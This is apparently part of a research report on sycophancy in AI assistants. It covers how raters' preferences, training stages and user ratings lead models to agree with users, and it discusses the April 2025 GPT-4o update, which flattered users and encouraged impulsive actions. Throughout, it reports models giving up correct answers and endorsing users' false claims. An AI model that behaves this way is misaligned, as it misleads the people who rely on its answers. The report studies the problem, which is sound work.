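None of these experiments varies both how sure people are beforehand and whether they learn the truth before rating the assistant, the two factors that determine slant in the 2006 model. An experiment could vary both by using factual questions that have known answers but that most people can't answer. The researchers would first give each person a strong or weak hint at random, so that differences in confidence did not simply reflect differences between people. The assistant would then agree or disagree in the same tone and at the same length. A random half of the participants would see the correct answer before rating the assistant, and the rest would not.

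If people infer accuracy from agreement, those who do not see the answer should favour the agreeing assistant more strongly the surer they are of their own view. With the numbers from the bypass example, the gap in the assistant's reputation would be zero for someone with no opinion, 0.07 for someone 70% sure and 0.20 for someone 90% sure. People who see the answer should give a correct assistant the same rating whether or not it agreed with them. If people instead enjoy agreement for its own sake, they should prefer the agreeing assistant even when they know that both assistants were right.

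The students' experience with the faulty programs suggests adding a condition in which people see only the consequences of following the advice. If their ratings then barely changed, developers could not rely on results to correct ratings, even in subjects where the results are obvious.

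## Evidence from training data and deployed assistants

In experiments, people often give higher ratings to assistants that agree with them. This changes how assistants behave only if the ratings that developers collect show the same preference and training passes it on. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined both conditions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants then in use and found that all five deferred to users. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

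### What raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of paid raters' choices gathered by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which came closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula for the raters' choices:

log odds that raters prefer answer A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

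Here φ is 1 if A has more of a feature than B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same collection. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

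Raters also favoured truthful answers. Each weight shows the effect of one feature when the others stay the same, so the result about matching views applies to answers that are equally truthful. If the user is wrong, an agreeing answer gains for matching the user's view but loses for being less truthful.

To test which effect is stronger, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to each: a convincing endorsement, a brief correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Paid raters who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

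The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. Raters therefore did worst where the false claim was most plausible, as the 2006 model predicts for readers who cannot check claims. They were judging someone else's misconception, so they had little reason to want it confirmed. This makes the result better evidence of inference than most experiments on users, although plausible falsehoods may also be easier to argue for convincingly.

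*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, covered more collections and found a weaker and less uniform preference. It used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
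|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters acting as the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% in the first two rows is close to the 60% in the earlier example, where strong training raised agreement with false claims from 20% to 65%. But the 59% covers all claims, and much of the preference came from cases where the user was right and an assistant should agree. When people made valid factual claims in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable 14 to 15 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable.

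The collections differ most when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, the same margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in favour in HH-RLHF and 2.3 points against in Community Alignment. The participants, questions and instructions all differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

All three collections favoured agreement more on contested moral claims than on contested factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the margin was 19.6 points for moral claims and 7.8 for factual ones. Raters can't look up the answer to either kind of question, so ease of checking doesn't readily explain the difference. A wish to be supported, or to support the person asking, explains it better.

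### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena also uses its votes to rank models publicly, which gives developers a second reason to please users. A high rank is a kind of reputation, and people choosing an assistant may take it as a sign of quality. But a vote, like a thumbs-up, reflects only what the voter knew at the time.

Chatbot Arena voters also judge answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues expect to produce more sycophancy. The Meta data give this some support. As the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the margin in favour of agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Paid raters may judge a serious question with more detachment when the problem isn't their own.

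Votes between two answers have one advantage over ratings of a single assistant's answers: the two answers usually come from different language models, so one may come from a better-informed source, as in Hörner and Onuchic's model. But their model requires voters to favour the less expected answer in a tie, and Chatbot Arena's voters lean towards the more agreeable one.

If agreement itself wins votes, a model that was always slightly more agreeable than an otherwise equal rival would win about 59% of their contests. The votes are not enough to establish that agreement is the cause, because agreeable answers may also be better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed the votes but did not study whether developers had made models more agreeable to climb the ranking.

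### From preferences to behaviour

Even a clear preference among raters may change an assistant less than the theory suggests. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the chosen answers less likely to endorse a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During its training, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise writing that the user liked. The reward model scored many qualities together, so its effect depended on which answers were being compared.

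The assistant was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages probably contributed too. Later researchers have tested this on models whose developers publish a copy after each stage. The first copy is the *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. The next has also learned to imitate example answers. Later copies have also been trained on preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request, and sometimes on checked answers.

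Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models with three measures of sycophancy. The next table covers the two models whose final training stage used checked answers. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| What the test counts | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs | After checked answers |
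|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on preference pairs raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons across the three models, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The models were already almost as sycophantic after training on example answers. In all three models' preference pairs, the winning answers were on average more strongly associated with sycophancy than the losing ones, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers as pairs.

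This is good evidence that sycophancy can develop before the preference stage, but weaker evidence about human ratings, because people supplied few, if any, of the preferences in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that other language models wrote the answers. For Tülu 3, an AI judge picked the winning answers. For OLMo 3, a judge picked about half of them, and most of the rest were chosen by a simple rule that favoured the answer from the larger of two models.

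Human ratings may also have influenced the models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that advanced assistants already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers. A new model that imitates those answers can learn the assistants' sycophancy without being trained on any ratings itself.

Preference pairs can also pass on sycophancy when no individual pair shows it. In OLMo 3's larger-beats-smaller pairs, the model that wrote the winning answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the losing answers. After the example-answer stage, OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers under pressure. Blank and colleagues found that training copies of it on these pairs raised the rate to 35%, while training with the winners and losers swapped lowered it to 0.6%. Yet in the full collection of about 260,000 examples, users corrected a fact in only 11, and none of those rewarded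 giving in to a mistaken user.

A person or judge can therefore pick the better answer every time and still make the assistant more sycophantic. The economic models leave this out, because in them a source slants only when doing so improves its reputation on the question at hand.

AI judges can also reward agreement directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy and had a language model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained with instructions that emphasised these values agreed without justification in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

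### Why studies of the same model disagree

Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's rate of giving up correct answers rose from 12% to 32% after its full preference stage, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points. Blank and colleagues challenged each answer once, whereas Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly strong rebuttals. Under that heavier pressure, the model gave up 60.5% of its correct answers even before the preference stage, which left less room to detect an increase.

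Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) identify a more general problem in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Whether a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly the user's claim affects it and how confident it was beforehand. Suppose one model assigns its own answer eight times the probability of the user's, and another assigns its own answer three times the probability. If the claim makes the user's answer five times as likely relative to the model's own in both cases, only the second model will change its answer.

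Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models. Every base model gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Models trained on human writing seem to learn some deference to credible sources before anyone rates their answers.

When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training changed its answer more often than its base model. When the objection named an alternative, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as weakly held ones. This looks like compliance, because a Bayesian would give up weakly held answers much more readily.

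### Ratings compared with checked answers

If ratings make an assistant sycophantic because raters cannot check its answers, rewarding correct answers should make it less sycophantic. The table does not show this. Scores rose after the checked-answer stage in five of six comparisons, though most changes were small. The largest was an 11.7-point rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's tendency to give up correct answers stayed about the same during this stage.

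None of these studies isolates the effect of checking answers. The checked-answer stage came after the preference stage, and the researchers did not compare it with further training on ratings from the same starting point. The checked-answer stage may also have rewarded the wrong skill. In the 2006 model, verification works because an outlet loses its reputation when it wrongly takes the reader's side. If the practice problems never include a user's mistaken belief, an assistant can learn to solve them without ever losing reward for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

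It is also hard to tell whether sycophancy is lower in subjects where people can check the answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had much lower sycophancy scores on the test of mathematics and medical questions than on the test of opinions, but the scores are not comparable because a model that ignored the user entirely would score zero on the first test and about 50% on the second.

The cleanest comparison comes from selecting answers instead of training a model. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies from it to each misconception, and had two judges pick the best reply. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth still picked one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies corrected the user. Both judges chose from the same replies, so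 the difference came entirely from the judge. This shows that a perfect check selects better answers, but it doesn't show whether training a model on checks would make it more honest on other subjects.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, some containing a user's mistake. One copy would receive ratings and the other checks. Researchers could then challenge both copies on subjects the checks had covered and on subjects they had not.

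### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and users' comments that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

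OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on users' immediate reactions and too little on how their use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

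Changing the balance between rewards can do this even if no reward is new or strongly biased. Neither account gives the weights, but the formula from Shapira and colleagues shows how it could happen. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement with false claims, while users' ratings score agreement 0.41 higher, as they do when raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. If users' ratings have 20% of the total weight, training with k = 5 reduces agreement with false claims from 20% to 10%. If they have 60% of the weight, the same training raises it from 20% to 32%.

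OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. The automated results mostly looked good, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy specifically. In a small user trial, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage data suggested that people liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

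The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. A model that had learned to please people when they rated it would score well on both. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, introduce an optional early testing phase, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when users like the model. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users later discovered which advice had been wrong, but in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users continued to prefer the sycophantic assistant.

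### When the user may be right

A test for sycophancy has to separate flattery from a reasonable change of mind. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a landlord may keep a deposit, and the tenant says the landlord must return it. If tenants who say this are right 60% of the time, and their information is independent of the assistant's, the assistant's confidence should fall to 73% by Bayes' rule. It should express more doubt but keep its answer. If such tenants are right 85% of the time, its confidence should fall to 41%, and it should change its answer. A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would misclassify the second case.

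*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by asking a model for the same probability in three ways. One version contains no opinion, one says that a named third person expects a certain outcome, and one says that the user expects it. The third person's opinion is also evidence, so the paper counts as sycophancy only the extra movement when the opinion is the user's. It measures movement in log odds. The next table converts some of its average results into probabilities for a model that starts at 50%.

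| Model | No opinion | A third person expects it | The user expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 49% | 76% |

A simple before-and-after test would make GPT-4o mini look much more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-4o mini's responses shift almost as much for a stranger as for the user, while Llama 3.2 1B's shift only for the user.

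The comparison assumes that the user's opinion is worth no more than the third person's. A tenant who has read her lease knows more about her case than someone the question merely names, so some of the extra movement may be justified. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss sycophancy, because a question that mentions only one person's opinion may imply that the user shares it.

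The researchers also test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They ask it how likely an outcome is before it sees a piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should report after seeing the evidence. Suppose this is 80% and the model reports 70%. If the user's opinion moves it to 78%, sycophancy has accidentally brought it closer to the probability implied by its earlier answers. If it had started at 88% and moved to 93%, sycophancy would have taken it further away. The researchers found both patterns in most of the models they tested.

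This check leaves the user's opinion out of the calculation, so it treats that opinion as carrying no information. It can detect inconsistent reasoning on questions with no known answer, such as moral ones, but it would also record an error when a model learned something from a well-informed user.

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. Starting from 50%, the trained model moves to 68% for the user, down from 76% before training, but it now moves to 66% for a third person. Its sycophancy has almost disappeared when measured by comparing the user with a third person, though much of that improvement came from deferring more to the third person.

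### Recent assistants and their users' profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues decided in advance which claims deserved a challenge, then sent 3,298 messages containing such claims to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Individual models wrongly agreed with between 0.2% and 48% of the messages. On average, models wrongly agreed 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time when the user seemed open to it. Agreeing would improve an assistant's ratings most among users who seem closed to disagreement, but models could also have learned to agree more with such users from ordinary human conversation.

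Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised unjustified agreement by 7.0 points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, including by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles and messages were artificial, and a language model graded the answers, though its grades matched the majority of human graders on 92% of a sample. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but not for estimating how often real users encounter sycophancy.

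### Why deployed assistants reveal little about causes

An assistant that agrees too readily may have learned to do so from human writing, example answers, users' ratings or an AI judge, or it may be responding to a stored profile. Its answers look much the same in each case. Shapira and colleagues note that most earlier evidence on preference training was observational and often did not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation method.

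The GPT-4o episode has the same limitation. Restoring the old version removed the new reward, the memory changes and the new data all at once, so OpenAI could not tell from the rollback which of them had caused the shift. It wrote only that users' ratings had "likely" amplified it. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have had to train versions that differed by one change at a time, much as Blank and colleagues did when they swapped the winning and losing answers.

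Users' approval can also influence an assistant without entering its training. A company that builds several versions and releases the one users like best is selecting for whatever pleases them. Suppose it has ten versions that differ only in how often they agree with users, and trial users slightly prefer the more agreeable ones. With a large enough trial, the company will release the most agreeable of the ten. Researchers who later examined that version's training would find no user ratings, even though the company chose it because of them.
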